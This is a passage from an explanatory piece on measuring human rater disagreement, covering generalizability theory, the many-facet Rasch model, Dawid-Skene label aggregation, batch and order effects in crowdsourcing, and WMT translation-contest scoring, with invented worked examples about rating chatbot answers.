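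The range is so wide partly because it depends on the two most extreme teachers and grows as more teachers take part. If the marks followed a bell curve, a range of 35 to 40 points among 142 teachers would imply a standard deviation of about 7. Two teachers picked at random would then differ by about 8 points on average, which is still enough to decide whether many pupils pass.

The teachers in Brimi's study came from a single school district, and all had received at least 18 hours of training in the same marking scheme. The 73 who marked the essay gave it marks from 50 to 96 on a 100-point scale. This spread doesn't by itself show that training fails, because each teacher decided how many points to give each part of the scheme. Brimi also acknowledges that the teachers' opinions may have affected their marks, since the essay argued that abortion should be illegal.

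Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise with mathematics and history in 1913. According to Meadows and Billington's review of marking research, they expected mathematics teachers to agree more closely, but the mathematics marks varied even more widely than those for English. One reason, they suggested, was that some teachers penalised the script's untidy appearance and others ignored it. The result came from a single script, so it can't settle how well people mark mathematics as a whole, and other evidence points the opposite way. Edgeworth's smallest discrepancy, 15%, was for geometry and history together. Karl Pearson, who studied marking at the London Matriculation examination, reports in *Statistical Investigations* that examiners' personal equations were larger in the humanities than in science.

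In 1915, Starch tried to reduce disagreement among teachers by making their marks follow a fixed distribution over five categories, from poor to excellent. *What We Know About Grading* reports that the average variability among teachers fell from 4.2 points out of 100 to 2.8. A fixed distribution gives harsh and generous teachers the same average mark, but if they have different pupils, it also gives a strong class and a weak class the same average.

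A study with one script also cannot show whether a teacher who gives it 60 is harsh on everything or dislikes that essay in particular. To find out, researchers need the same teachers to mark several scripts.

### Generalizability theory

In 1972 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory, a general method for such data. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, calls the theory's two steps G studies and D studies. A G study estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source. A D study uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be under another design, such as one with more raters.

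In this invented G study, two raters score the same five chatbot answers out of 10.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The squared distances of the ten scores from the overall average of 6 add up to 34, which can be divided among the sources. The answers' averages lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points from 6, and the squares of these distances total 10. Each average stands for two scores, so the answers contribute 20. The raters' averages each lie 1 point from 6 and stand for five scores, so the raters contribute 10. The remaining 4 comes from interaction and noise, which can't be separated because each rater scored each answer only once.

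Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (the number of independent differences that it contains) gives the mean squares.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 | 4 | 5 | (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.0 |
| Raters | 10 | 1 | 10 | (10 − 1) / 5 = 1.8 |
| Interaction and noise | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The subtraction in the last column is needed because interaction and noise would make the averages differ even if all the answers were equally good and all the raters equally strict. The mean square for answers therefore estimates twice the answer variance plus the residual variance of 1, and the mean square for raters estimates five times the rater variance plus the same residual variance.

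The estimate of 1.8 for severity is extremely rough because it rests on a single difference between two raters. If severity follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to about 2,000. A real G study needs far more than two raters, however many answers they score.

The D study then predicts the reliability of an average over n raters who all score every answer:

relative reliability = answers / (answers + residual/n)

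absolute reliability = answers / (answers + raters/n + residual/n)

| Raters | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 3.0 = 0.67 | 2 / 4.8 = 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 / 2.5 = 0.80 | 2 / 3.4 = 0.59 |
| 4 | 2 / 2.25 = 0.89 | 2 / 2.7 = 0.74 |

The technical names are the generalizability coefficient and the index of dependability. *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* (Brennan, 2021) covers both for this kind of design. Like the two versions of the intraclass correlation in the first section, they differ only in whether rater severity counts as error. It doesn't count for a ranking when every rater scores every answer. In the example, the two raters never put a pair of answers in opposite orders, although each has some ties. But the pass rate can depend on who is marking even when the ranking is fairly reliable. If the company released only answers that scored at least 6,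 Rater 1 would release one of the five answers and Rater 2 would release three.

In a nested design, where each answer goes to a different rater, differences in rater severity also affect the ranking. A company that finds a relative reliability of 0.67 in a crossed pilot study should therefore expect only 0.42 if its main study is nested.

The method can also estimate error from sources other than raters. In one of NCME's examples, which includes both tasks and raters, the largest error component is the interaction between persons and tasks, at 0.05, because people who do well on one task may do badly on the next. The interaction between persons and raters contributes 0.02 and rater severity 0.01. With results like these, an evaluator would reduce error more by adding tasks than by adding raters.

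### The many-facet Rasch model

A G study estimates how much severity varies across a group of raters, but it doesn't adjust a person's score for the severity of the examiner who marked their work. In 1989 the measurement researcher John Michael Linacre published a model that does, the many-facet Rasch model. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Linacre's model adds other facets, or things that affect a score, such as raters.

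For each step up the scale, the model gives the odds that a rater chooses the higher category over the one just below it:

log-odds of category k over category k − 1 = item quality − rater severity − threshold k

The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the logit. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. The threshold measures how hard it is to reach category k in general. Severity is subtracted, so harsh raters have positive values, the reverse of the convention in the score equation above.

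Suppose the categories are fail, pass and distinction, with thresholds of −1 for a pass and +1 for a distinction. A chatbot answer has quality 0.5. A strict rater has severity +1 and a lenient one −1. Subtracting the strict rater's severity and the relevant threshold from the quality gives log-odds of 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5 for a pass over a fail, and 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5 for a distinction over a pass. The three categories then have weights of 1 for a fail, e^0.5 = 1.65 for a pass, and e^(0.5 − 1.5) = 0.37 for a distinction. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.02, gives probabilities of 33% for a fail, 55% for a pass and 12% for a distinction. The same steps for the lenient rater give 3%, 37% and 60%.

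| Quality of the answer | Chance of at least a pass, strict rater | Chance of at least a pass, lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 19% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 97% |
| 4.0 | over 99% | over 99% |

The raters differ in severity by 2 logits in every row, but their pass rates differ by 48 percentage points in the first row, 30 in the second and almost none in the third. The model improves on subtracting a fixed number of points from each lenient rater's scores because it allows for the fact that nearly every rater gives an excellent answer top marks. When one rater judges two answers, the rater's severity cancels, so the difference between the answers' log-odds depends only on their difference in quality.

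A computer program estimates the qualities, severities and thresholds together by searching for the values that make the observed scores most likely. It uses only the scores that exist, so empty cells in the grid do not by themselves prevent estimation.

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes applied the model to essays by 307 people who took a test of German as a foreign language in 2001. Eighteen trained specialists scored the essays on a four-level scale, normally with two raters per essay. The raters' severity spanned 4.64 logits, about a third of the range in the writers' proficiency. On the four-level scale, the harshest rater would score an average essay 1.23 levels below the most lenient.

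Eckes used the estimates to calculate a "fair score" for each writer, the score expected from a rater of average severity. One writer's six ratings averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4 on the test, but the writer's fair score of 4.84 rounds to level 5.

The analysis also shows that agreement can be misleading. The two harshest of the 18 raters agreed exactly on 12 of 20 essays, one of the best results in the group, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84. Another pair agreed on only 5 of 21 essays, but the same person gave the higher score in all 16 disagreements, so most of their disagreement came from a difference in severity that the model can correct.

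Fair scores are fair only relative to the average rater in the analysis. If all 18 raters had been too harsh, the fair scores would have been too low, and no one could have detected this from the scores alone. Eckes's raters may also have differed in harshness more than raters usually do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who applied the model to AI summaries in 2026, cite research that found large rater effects were uncommon among the experienced, long-term raters of big testing companies.

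### Why the raters must be linked

The model still needs a connected design. If two groups of raters mark separate sets of answers, with no raters or answers in common, 1 logit can be added to the severity of every rater in the second group and to the quality of every answer they marked. Quality minus severity stays the same for every score, so both sets of estimates fit the data equally well, however many scores there are.

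Software may still print estimates for both groups, because analysts have to fix a zero point. Setting each group's average severity to zero, for example, assumes that the groups are equally strict, and the analyst should state that assumption.

Eckes's essays came close to this problem. The regular pairs of raters formed three groups, of seven, eight and two people, with no essays in common. The testers therefore had an eighteenth rater score two essays from the workload of each of the other 17, adding 34 readings to the 614 regular ones. This took little extra marking, but it linked the groups only weakly, since every comparison between them depends on one person. The group of two raters is connected to the others by at most four essays. If the linking rater happened to dislike those four, both members of the small group would look more lenient than they are, and the writers they marked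 would receive fair scores that are too low.

### The catalogue of rater effects

Researchers discuss and model severity more often than any other rater effect, but raters also differ in other ways. The standard list of rater effects comes from educational measurement.

| Effect | What the rater does | How it shows in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | Scores nearly everything lower or higher than others do | A steady gap from other raters on the same items |
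| Centrality | Avoids both ends of the scale | Too many middling scores |
| Extremity | Favors the ends of the scale | Too few middling scores |
| Restricted range | Uses only one part of the scale, which may be the top or the bottom | Scores bunch together, and their average may be high or low |
| Halo | Lets an overall impression or one striking feature decide every criterion | Scores for separate criteria are too similar |
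| Drift | Changes standard over time | The same item receives a different score later |

Each of these patterns can also result from correct marking. One of Eckes's raters gave only the top two levels to 20 essays, which would be right if all 20 were good, but the second marker put 11 of them at the second-lowest level. An answer that is accurate and clear deserves high scores for both accuracy and clarity, so similar scores don't prove halo. Eckes and Jin (2022) note that many-facet models long had no specific way to measure halo. Jin and Chiu provided one the same year.

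Centrality is easier to add to the model. The analyst gives each rater separate thresholds, and a rater who avoids the ends of the scale has thresholds that are far apart. With the thresholds of −1 and +1 from the example above, a rater of average severity gives an answer of quality 0 the middle category 58% of the time. With thresholds of −3 and +3, the same rater does so 91% of the time. The wider thresholds don't make the rater harsher, but only a very good or very bad answer is likely to get anything except a pass.

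Analysts also use fit statistics to look for raters whose scores fit the model poorly. For each score, they subtract the model's predicted score, divide by the predicted standard deviation and square the result. The average of these values across a rater's scores should be about 1. Linacre suggested accepting averages between 0.5 and 1.5, and others prefer a narrower range. A high average suggests an erratic rater, while a low one means that the scores are too predictable, which may be a sign of centrality, halo or two markers conferring.

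Detecting drift in a rater's severity requires knowing when each rating was made. If a rater is 0.5 logits harsh in the first week and 0.5 lenient in the last, a single estimate of severity comes out near zero, and the rater appears to be neither harsh nor lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* counts drift among the classical rater effects and looks for its equivalent in AI systems that grade essays, as the section on changing graders describes.

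### Double marking and seeded scripts

Testing bodies try to catch these effects during marking. In double marking, two examiners mark the same script independently, and the board may average their marks or call in a third examiner when the marks differ widely. This limits any one examiner's effect on the result, but two harsh markers will agree with each other, as the pair in Eckes's data did. Changing the pairs regularly helps because it compares each examiner with many colleagues and keeps the design connected.

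The second marker should not see the first examiner's marks, because agreement may then only reflect deference to them. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* describes a test of this effect with English and Classical Greek scripts. Senior examiners received one pack of 100 scripts with the first examiner's marks and comments left on, and another pack of 100 with the marks and comments removed.

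In a system described in *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, boards also check a sample of each examiner's scripts against the marks of the principal examiner or a team leader. In many examinations, an examiner whose marks fall outside an agreed tolerance cannot continue. This makes one person's marks the standard, including any peculiarities of that person's taste.

A tolerance for single scripts can also miss a steady bias. If the tolerance is 3 marks either way and an examiner always marks 2 too low, every script passes the check even though each candidate loses 2 marks. The board needs to look at the average difference as well.

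The board mixes seeded scripts, which already have an agreed mark, into an examiner's ordinary work without identifying them. Because the examiner can't take special care over them, they are a better guide to normal marking than a test before the job starts. Spreading them over the whole marking period also lets the board detect drift. But a handful of scripts is too few to detect a small bias reliably. If an examiner's marks vary around the agreed mark with a standard deviation of 3, the average over ten seeded scripts has a standard error of 3/√10, or about 0.95 marks. A bias of 2 marks would barely stand out, and a bias of 1 would usually go unnoticed.

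### Raters who value different things

Suppose one chatbot's answer is accurate but clumsy, and another's is fluent but contains a mistake. The first rater cares most about accuracy and gives them 5 and 3. The second cares most about style and gives them 3 and 5. Both raters average 4, so neither is harsher, and a correction for severity would not change their scores, even though they would choose different chatbots.

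The basic many-facet model cannot represent this because it gives each rater a single severity that applies to every item and criterion. Raters are less uniform than that, even after training. Eckes cites studies in which experienced raters fell into types, with some concentrating on vocabulary and syntax and others giving more weight to correctness or fluency. An early study in *What We Know About Grading* found that differences in how teachers valued the elements of a paper, including content and form, influenced marks more than differences in their overall standards.

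Analysts can extend the model with interaction terms, such as a separate severity for each rater on each criterion. This requires many more scores, because every combination needs its own estimate. For categories without an order, a model that Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 estimates how often each rater confuses one category with another. Crowdsourcing researchers later used it widely.

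The book *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gave these kinds of disagreement names that are now common outside educational measurement. Level noise is variation in judges' average severity. Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases, which is the rater-by-item interaction in the score equation. Occasion noise is variation in how the same judge responds to the same case at different times, and it belongs to the noise term. Correcting for a rater's average severity reduces only level noise. In Edgeworth's English compositions, the constant gap between the two examiners accounted for 9% of the squared differences, so even a perfect correction would have left them nearly as far apart as before.

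Separating pattern noise from occasion noise requires the same examiner to mark the same work twice. Edgeworth reports one small trial of this, in which Mrs Bryant of the North London Collegiate School re-marked forty geometry papers after some weeks. After a correction for a difference in scale, her two sets of marks typically differed by 12% of the average mark. Edgeworth's figure for different examiners in geometry and history was 15%. Squaring the two figures to compare variances suggests that nearly two-thirds of the apparent disagreement between examiners was inconsistency within each examiner. However, the two figures come from different sets of papers, and the 12% is based on only one careful teacher.

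A larger test came from an inquiry under the educationist Sir Philip Hartog. According to a 1935 press report, the United Press Association's *Chance of Pass*, 14 experienced examiners marked 15 school certificate scripts that had all originally received the same moderate mark, and gave them more than 40 different marks. When the examiners marked the scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of the 210 cases, or 44%. That rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary scripts, because the inquiry chose middling ones, on which a few marks can change the verdict. Some of the changes may also be due to drift, with examiners becoming stricter or more lenient between the two markings.

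## Crowdsourced labels and the effect of items shown together, 2008 to 2017

Crowdsourcing platforms send small tasks to large numbers of strangers, most of whom label only a few items, whereas an examination board can choose its markers, train them and keep them for years. In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues published labels that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had given to several sets of texts. Many researchers have since relied on such labels because the combined labels of ordinary people are often as good as an expert's. But combining labels works best when workers make their mistakes independently, and the way platforms present the work can prevent that.

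### Why workers see several items at once

A worker has to read a whole document to decide whether a comment is relevant to it. If five comments on the same document appear in one task, the worker reads it once instead of five times. Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, note that workers also prefer such tasks because they spend less time switching between tasks.

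The drawback of showing items together is that they affect one another's labels. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of workers labeling film reviews as positive or not. "Average In The Extreme" doesn't seem positive by itself, but it may next to "Stack of Lies". Karpinska and colleagues found a similar effect on scores when they showed stories in pairs.

The usual ways of combining labels don't account for this. Majority voting gives each item the label that most workers chose. It is based on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With workers who are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time and a majority vote of 101 is right 98%. If all 101 workers saw the same misleading item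 next to the one they were labeling, their errors are not independent and the calculation no longer holds.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting also gives a careless worker as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene had already published a model that weights them differently (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979). They designed it for patient records, which contain errors, and where nobody knows the patient's true answers.

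The model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true class. With only two labels, two numbers per rater determine the table. In this invented example, three raters check chatbot answers and flag the unacceptable ones.

| | Share of unacceptable answers flagged | Share of acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 40% | 10% |
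| Rater 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 2% |

Suppose 20% of answers are unacceptable and only rater 3 flags a certain answer. A majority vote would accept it. The chance that an answer is unacceptable and receives these three labels is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.065. The chance that it is acceptable and receives them is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.013. The first figure is five times the second, so there is an 83% chance that the answer is unacceptable.

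In practice, nobody knows these percentages in advance. A computer estimates them in alternation with the true labels:

1. Make a first guess at each item's true label, for example from the workers' votes.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label to items of each kind. This produces the confusion matrices and the share of items of each kind.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item, as in the example.
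4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a crowdsourcing company's software, calls step 3 the E-step (expectation) and step 2 the M-step (maximization). The whole procedure is the EM algorithm. An item with an uncertain label is split between the possible labels, so the answer above would enter the next round of step 2 as 0.83 of an unacceptable answer and 0.17 of an acceptable one.

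Felt, Ringger and colleagues (2015) point out in *Early Gains Matter* that majority voting is a special case of this model, in which all labels are equally common and all raters equally reliable. They add that a majority vote is often enough when raters are highly accurate.

### When most raters make the same mistake

A confusion matrix describes a rater's habits across all items. The model assumes that nothing about an item except its true label makes raters err together, so it cannot represent an item that misleads nearly everyone.

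Items that most raters label incorrectly can be common. In Galaxy Zoo 2, volunteers classify images of galaxies and other objects in the sky. Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found that on 23% of the tasks, the majority of 20 people disagreed with the reference answer. More votes would not have helped, since certain features of the images led people to make the same mistake. If the Dawid-Skene procedure takes its first guesses from the votes, it starts with the majority's mistake and may then estimate that the few people who were right are unreliable.

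Kamar and colleagues made the inferred labels more accurate by extending the model so that the confusion matrices depend on measured features of each image, and by giving it some correct answers from experts. Most workers label too few items to estimate a separate matrix for each of them, so the team also developed a hybrid model. It relies mainly on a matrix shared by all workers when it has little data on a worker, and mainly on the worker's own matrix when it has plenty.

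The other items on the screen can mislead workers, just as a feature of an image can. If every worker sees a mediocre chatbot answer next to the same terrible one, they may all rate the mediocre answer too highly, and the Dawid-Skene model would treat their labels as independent evidence that it is good.

### The same comment in two batches

Zhuang and Young (2015), in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, found this kind of interference in labels for LinkedIn comments. LinkedIn wanted to identify inappropriate comments, such as advertising, profanity or a bare web link. Workers on CrowdFlower, another crowdsourcing platform, saw up to five comments on the same post at once.

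One comment consisted of a short phrase and a link to a YouTube video. In one batch, the other four comments linked to the same video, and most workers accepted the comment. In another batch with identical instructions, it was the only comment with a link, and most workers flagged it.

To test the effect more widely, Zhuang and Young took comments that trained LinkedIn employees had already labelled and placed each one in batches with different sets of other comments. No worker labelled the same comment twice. Workers were significantly less likely to flag an inappropriate comment if the batch contained at least one other inappropriate comment. They were more likely to flag an acceptable comment if the batch contained at least two inappropriate ones.

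Showing comments in a batch also had a benefit, because workers wrongly flagged fewer acceptable comments than when they saw each one alone. Zhuang and Young suggest that the other comments in a batch sometimes remind workers of the finer points of the rules.

### The batch annotation model

Zhuang and colleagues then built a model of how workers label a batch. Each item has an inherent score, η, which is the probability that its correct label is positive. (On LinkedIn, "positive" meant inappropriate.) They assumed that a worker handles each batch in one of two ways.

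With probability λ, the worker judges every item alone and marks each one positive with a probability equal to its inherent score. Otherwise the worker ranks the items against each other, chooses a number τ, and marks the top τ items positive and the rest negative. The value of τ varies from batch to batch, and its distribution reflects how many positive items workers expect to find. If they think positive items are rare, τ will usually be 0 or 1.

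The ranking follows the Plackett-Luce rule, which fills the places one at a time from the top. Each remaining item's chance of taking the next place is its score divided by the total score of all the remaining items. For three items with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the total is 1.4. The best item comes first with probability 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%. If it does, the middle item takes second place with probability 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. The correct order has a probability of 0.57 × 0.67, or 38%. Mistakes in the ranking become rarer as the scores get further apart.

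A batch of two items shows how one item's label can depend on the other item. Suppose λ = 0.5 and a worker who compares the items always marks exactly one positive (τ = 1). The item of interest has a score of 0.4.

| Score of the other item | Chance of a positive label if judged alone | Chance if compared | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67 | 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.53 |
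| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33 | 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.37 |

The item is more likely negative than positive, so "negative" is the best label for it. When it is shown next to the weaker item, however, slightly more than half of all workers will mark it positive. The majority label is then wrong 56% of the time with five workers, 75% with 101, and 98% with 1,001. This reverses Condorcet's result, because adding workers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

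### Estimating and removing the bias

The correction has two stages. In the first, the researchers again use an EM algorithm, which estimates λ and the probability of each value of τ from items with known labels. For each batch, the algorithm uses the worker's labels to calculate the probability that the worker judged each item on its own. It then sets λ to the average of these probabilities and repeats the process. If a worker flags exactly the right comments, either way of judging could explain the labels. But if a worker flags one comment in a batch of five harmless ones, the worker more likely compared the comments with each other.

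The second stage keeps λ and the probabilities for τ fixed and searches for the inherent scores that make the workers' labels on the remaining items most likely. An item with an estimated score above 0.5 gets a positive label. In effect, a worker's positive label counts for less if it could easily have come from comparing the item with weaker ones shown alongside it.

For the LinkedIn test, Zhuang and colleagues trained the model on 1,099 batches that workers had labelled in a qualifying quiz. They tested it on 5,267 other batches of five comments each, which covered 651 comments with about 40 labels per comment. The estimate of λ was 0.79, so workers seemed to judge each comment on its own merits in about four-fifths of batches. In over 60% of the remaining batches, they flagged no comments, and in about 25% they flagged one.

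These figures suggest that at least 0.21 × 0.6, or about 13%, of workers would let through even a blatantly inappropriate comment because they compared the items and decided to flag none.

The researchers compared four ways of using the labels to decide whether to flag a comment. Majority voting flags a comment if more than half of the workers flagged it. A tuned version uses the threshold that worked best on the training batches instead of one half. A third method uses only the Plackett-Luce ranking, as if workers always compared comments with one another. The published percentages imply the following counts.

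| Method | Inappropriate comments found, out of 113 | Acceptable comments wrongly flagged, out of 538 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90 | 6 | 86.1% |
| Majority vote with tuned threshold | 96 | 8 | 88.5% |
| Plackett-Luce ranking only | 94 | 16 | 84.3% |
| Batch annotation model | 99 | 7 | 90.4% |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged comments that are really inappropriate) with recall (the share of inappropriate comments that the method finds):

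F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The batch model made the fewest errors on the 651 comments. It made 21, compared with 25 for the tuned majority vote and 29 for the plain majority vote. Its lead over the tuned vote is too small to be significant. Even if it corrected four of the tuned vote's errors and made no new ones, a sign test would give p = 0.125. Its lead over the plain vote is more convincing.

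A stronger argument for the model is that it needs few items with known labels. With only 100 training batches, its F1 score stayed at about 90%, while the tuned majority vote's fell to 75%.

### Why more labels did not help

Zhuang and colleagues also simulated workers who followed the batch model with λ = 0.5, varying the number of labels while keeping the number of items fixed. Plain majority voting had an F1 score of around 30% with about 10 labels per item and 18% with about 50.

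When workers in the simulation compared items, they usually marked few as positive, so even most of the truly positive items tended to receive positive labels from fewer than half of the workers. With 10 labels per item, some of these items still got a majority by chance, but with 50, chance had less effect and the majority vote missed nearly all of them.

Lowering the threshold largely solved the problem. With 50 labels per item, the tuned majority vote scored 72% and the batch model 74%, and with 100 labels the two were about equal. This is probably because each simulated item appeared with many random items, whose influence averaged out. A lower threshold can correct the general reluctance to mark items positive that remained, but not the label of an item that always appears next to the same strong or weak items.

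The simulated bias was also much stronger than the bias on LinkedIn, where the plain majority vote did reasonably well. Since the batch model generated the simulated labels, it had an advantage over the other methods that it wouldn't have with real workers.

### What the correction assumes

The model gives all workers the same λ and the same probabilities for τ. It therefore treats any difference between a strict worker and a lenient one as chance, whereas the Dawid-Skene model measures such differences. Zhuang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that most workers do too little work for individual estimates, and they say the model could be extended.

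The correction also needs a new set of items with known labels for each kind of task, because workers looking for spam may expect a different number of positives than workers judging film reviews. For the LinkedIn comments, nine employees supplied the known labels, using the same interface as the crowd workers and also judging in batches. If the other comments in a batch influenced the employees too, the "correct" labels contain some of the same bias, and the test can't measure how much of it remains after the correction.

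The estimate of λ may be too low. When Zhuang and colleagues know only an item's correct label, they set its inherent score to almost exactly 0 or 1. In their model, a worker who judges items alone then almost never makes a mistake, so ordinary carelessness is counted as an effect of comparison. If they did this for the LinkedIn comments, some of the remaining 21% is probably inattention.

The model also fits some of the earlier evidence badly. Because τ doesn't depend on what is in the batch, inappropriate comments should take the top places and make an acceptable comment shown with them less likely to be flagged. Zhuang and Young observed the opposite. Their statistical model, which adjusted for the content of the comments, suggested that workers tended to flag either none or all of a batch, whereas the later model suggested that workers rarely flagged more than one when comparing comments.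 Both studies support a batch effect, but they disagree about its form.

All these tests used yes-or-no labels. Zhuang and colleagues describe how to adapt the method to ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, but did not test this adaptation.

### Effects of the order of items

Workers who see items one at a time can still compare each item with earlier ones. Information retrieval researchers, who study search engines, call one form of this threshold priming. When human assessors judge whether documents are relevant to a search, the documents they see early on may set the standard for later ones. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues studied this effect in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (2013). According to the summary in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), assessors who had seen poor documents first tended to give higher scores to those that followed.

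This is a contrast effect, which, like assimilation and the gambler's fallacy, could also link one court decision to the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for all three in existing sets of crowdsourced labels, with a regression of this form:

current label = constant + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × correct label + noise

If workers judge each item only on its merits, β₁ should be zero. A positive value means that each label resembles the previous one more than it should, and a negative value means that labels alternate too much.

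Two of the datasets came from Snow and colleagues. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first. After Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who gave every item the same label, β₁ was negative in both datasets. In the event task, a worker with a 50% chance of giving a label when their previous label was different would have a 38% chance when it was the same. In the sentence task, the 50% chance would drop to 45%.

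Ratings of machine translations showed the reverse effect, with good workers giving slightly higher scores after a high score (β₁ = 0.03). At least 15 workers scored each set of 100 translations on a 100-point scale. The effect was about three times as large in the first third of the set as in the last, possibly because workers were still learning to use the scale. Among workers whom the quality checks had rejected, β₁ was 0.19 and did not decline over the set.

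All the workers saw each set in the same order, so averaging their scores did not remove the effect. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one when the scores came from one worker, and 0.12 higher when the scores were averaged over 15 workers. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because there were only 12 sets and better translations may have happened to follow good ones. The regression, which adjusts for the quality of each translation, implies a gap of about 0.07.

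Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a different random order. The preceding translation's effect on a score then acts as independent noise, which shrinks as more workers score each item. They don't expect the effect to change system rankings much in these data, because the systems' translations appeared in random order. But an organiser could raise one system's score by always placing its output after a good translation.

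### Later evidence, 2024 to 2025

A worker's standard can also change during a batch, regardless of the previous item. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), using 3,000 tweets in random batches of 50. Each of 908 American participants labelled one batch for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

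Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom, but their design can't confirm it. Up to 15 people labelled each batch, all in the same order, so the tweets near the end may simply have been milder. The published standard errors were also calculated as if all 44,550 labels were independent, even though 15 labels of one tweet provide little more information about the effect of its position than a few would. If labels of the same tweet correlate at 0.3, for example, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2 and the standard errors should be 2.3 times as large. The decline for offensive language would still be significant, but the decline for hate speech would not.

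Task layout had a larger effect in an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers. Asking about hate speech and offensive language on two screens instead of one changed the share of tweets with each label by five to seven percentage points.

Replacing the workers with language models does not necessarily remove these effects. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* found that models judging the relevance of documents in batches showed threshold priming, in which earlier judgments influence later ones. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assigning a model a simulated personality changes the strength of this effect.

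## Machine translation contests and the assignment of raters to systems, 2013 to 2026

Since 2006, research groups have entered translation systems in contests at WMT, an annual workshop that became the Conference on Machine Translation. All the systems translate the same texts, people rate the results, and the organisers publish a ranking for each language pair, such as English to German. Because nobody has time to rate everything, the organisers must decide who rates which translations. They have changed how they do this several times and published the ratings, so other researchers have been able to test how much the assignment matters.

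### From rankings to z-scores

Before 2017, the official method had raters rank five translations of the same passage from best to worst. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, recounts a problem the organisers had noticed in 2011. A system lost more often if it happened to appear next to a human translation, and won more often next to poor translations.

In 2013, Yvette Graham and colleagues had proposed direct assessment, in which a rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. WMT made this its main method in 2017. Each set of 100 translations contained roughly equal shares from all the systems, so a harsh rater would lower all their averages about equally. The organisers also converted each score to a z-score:

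z = (score − mean of the rater's scores) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

Suppose a strict rater's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a lenient rater's average 70 with a standard deviation of 20. When standardized, a score of 60 becomes +1 from the strict rater and −0.5 from the lenient one. Subtracting each rater's mean removes differences in severity, and dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for how much of the scale each rater uses.

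The correction assumes that the raters saw comparable work. If the second rater received better translations, the subtraction removes a real difference in quality. In an example from Knowles, the z-score of a translation rated 50 depends on the other three translations the rater scored, even if the rater's standard stays the same. The z-score is 0 when the four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, +0.39 when they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 when they are 25, 50, 75 and 100.

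### How whole documents upset the balance

In 2019, WMT began showing raters whole documents, because a sentence can look fine alone and be wrong in context. Raters still scored each segment (usually a sentence). The organisers pooled every system's version of every document and drew versions at random to make sets of up to 70 segments. Many contests had ten or more systems and documents of more than ten segments, so one set often couldn't include every system.

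As a result, some systems were rated alongside strong translations more often than others were. In the 2019 contest for English to Lithuanian, the systems online-A and MSRA-MASS-c each appeared in 44 sets. The human translation, which scored well on nearly every document, was in 29 of MSRA-MASS-c's sets but 19 of online-A's. A strong translation raises the mean of its set and so lowers the z-scores of the other translations in it. On one of WMT's two rating platforms, the organisers calculated the mean separately for each set, even if the same person had rated several.

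If z-scores corrected only for raters' habits, deleting one system's scores should not change the order of the others. Knowles tested this on rankings from 2018 to 2020.

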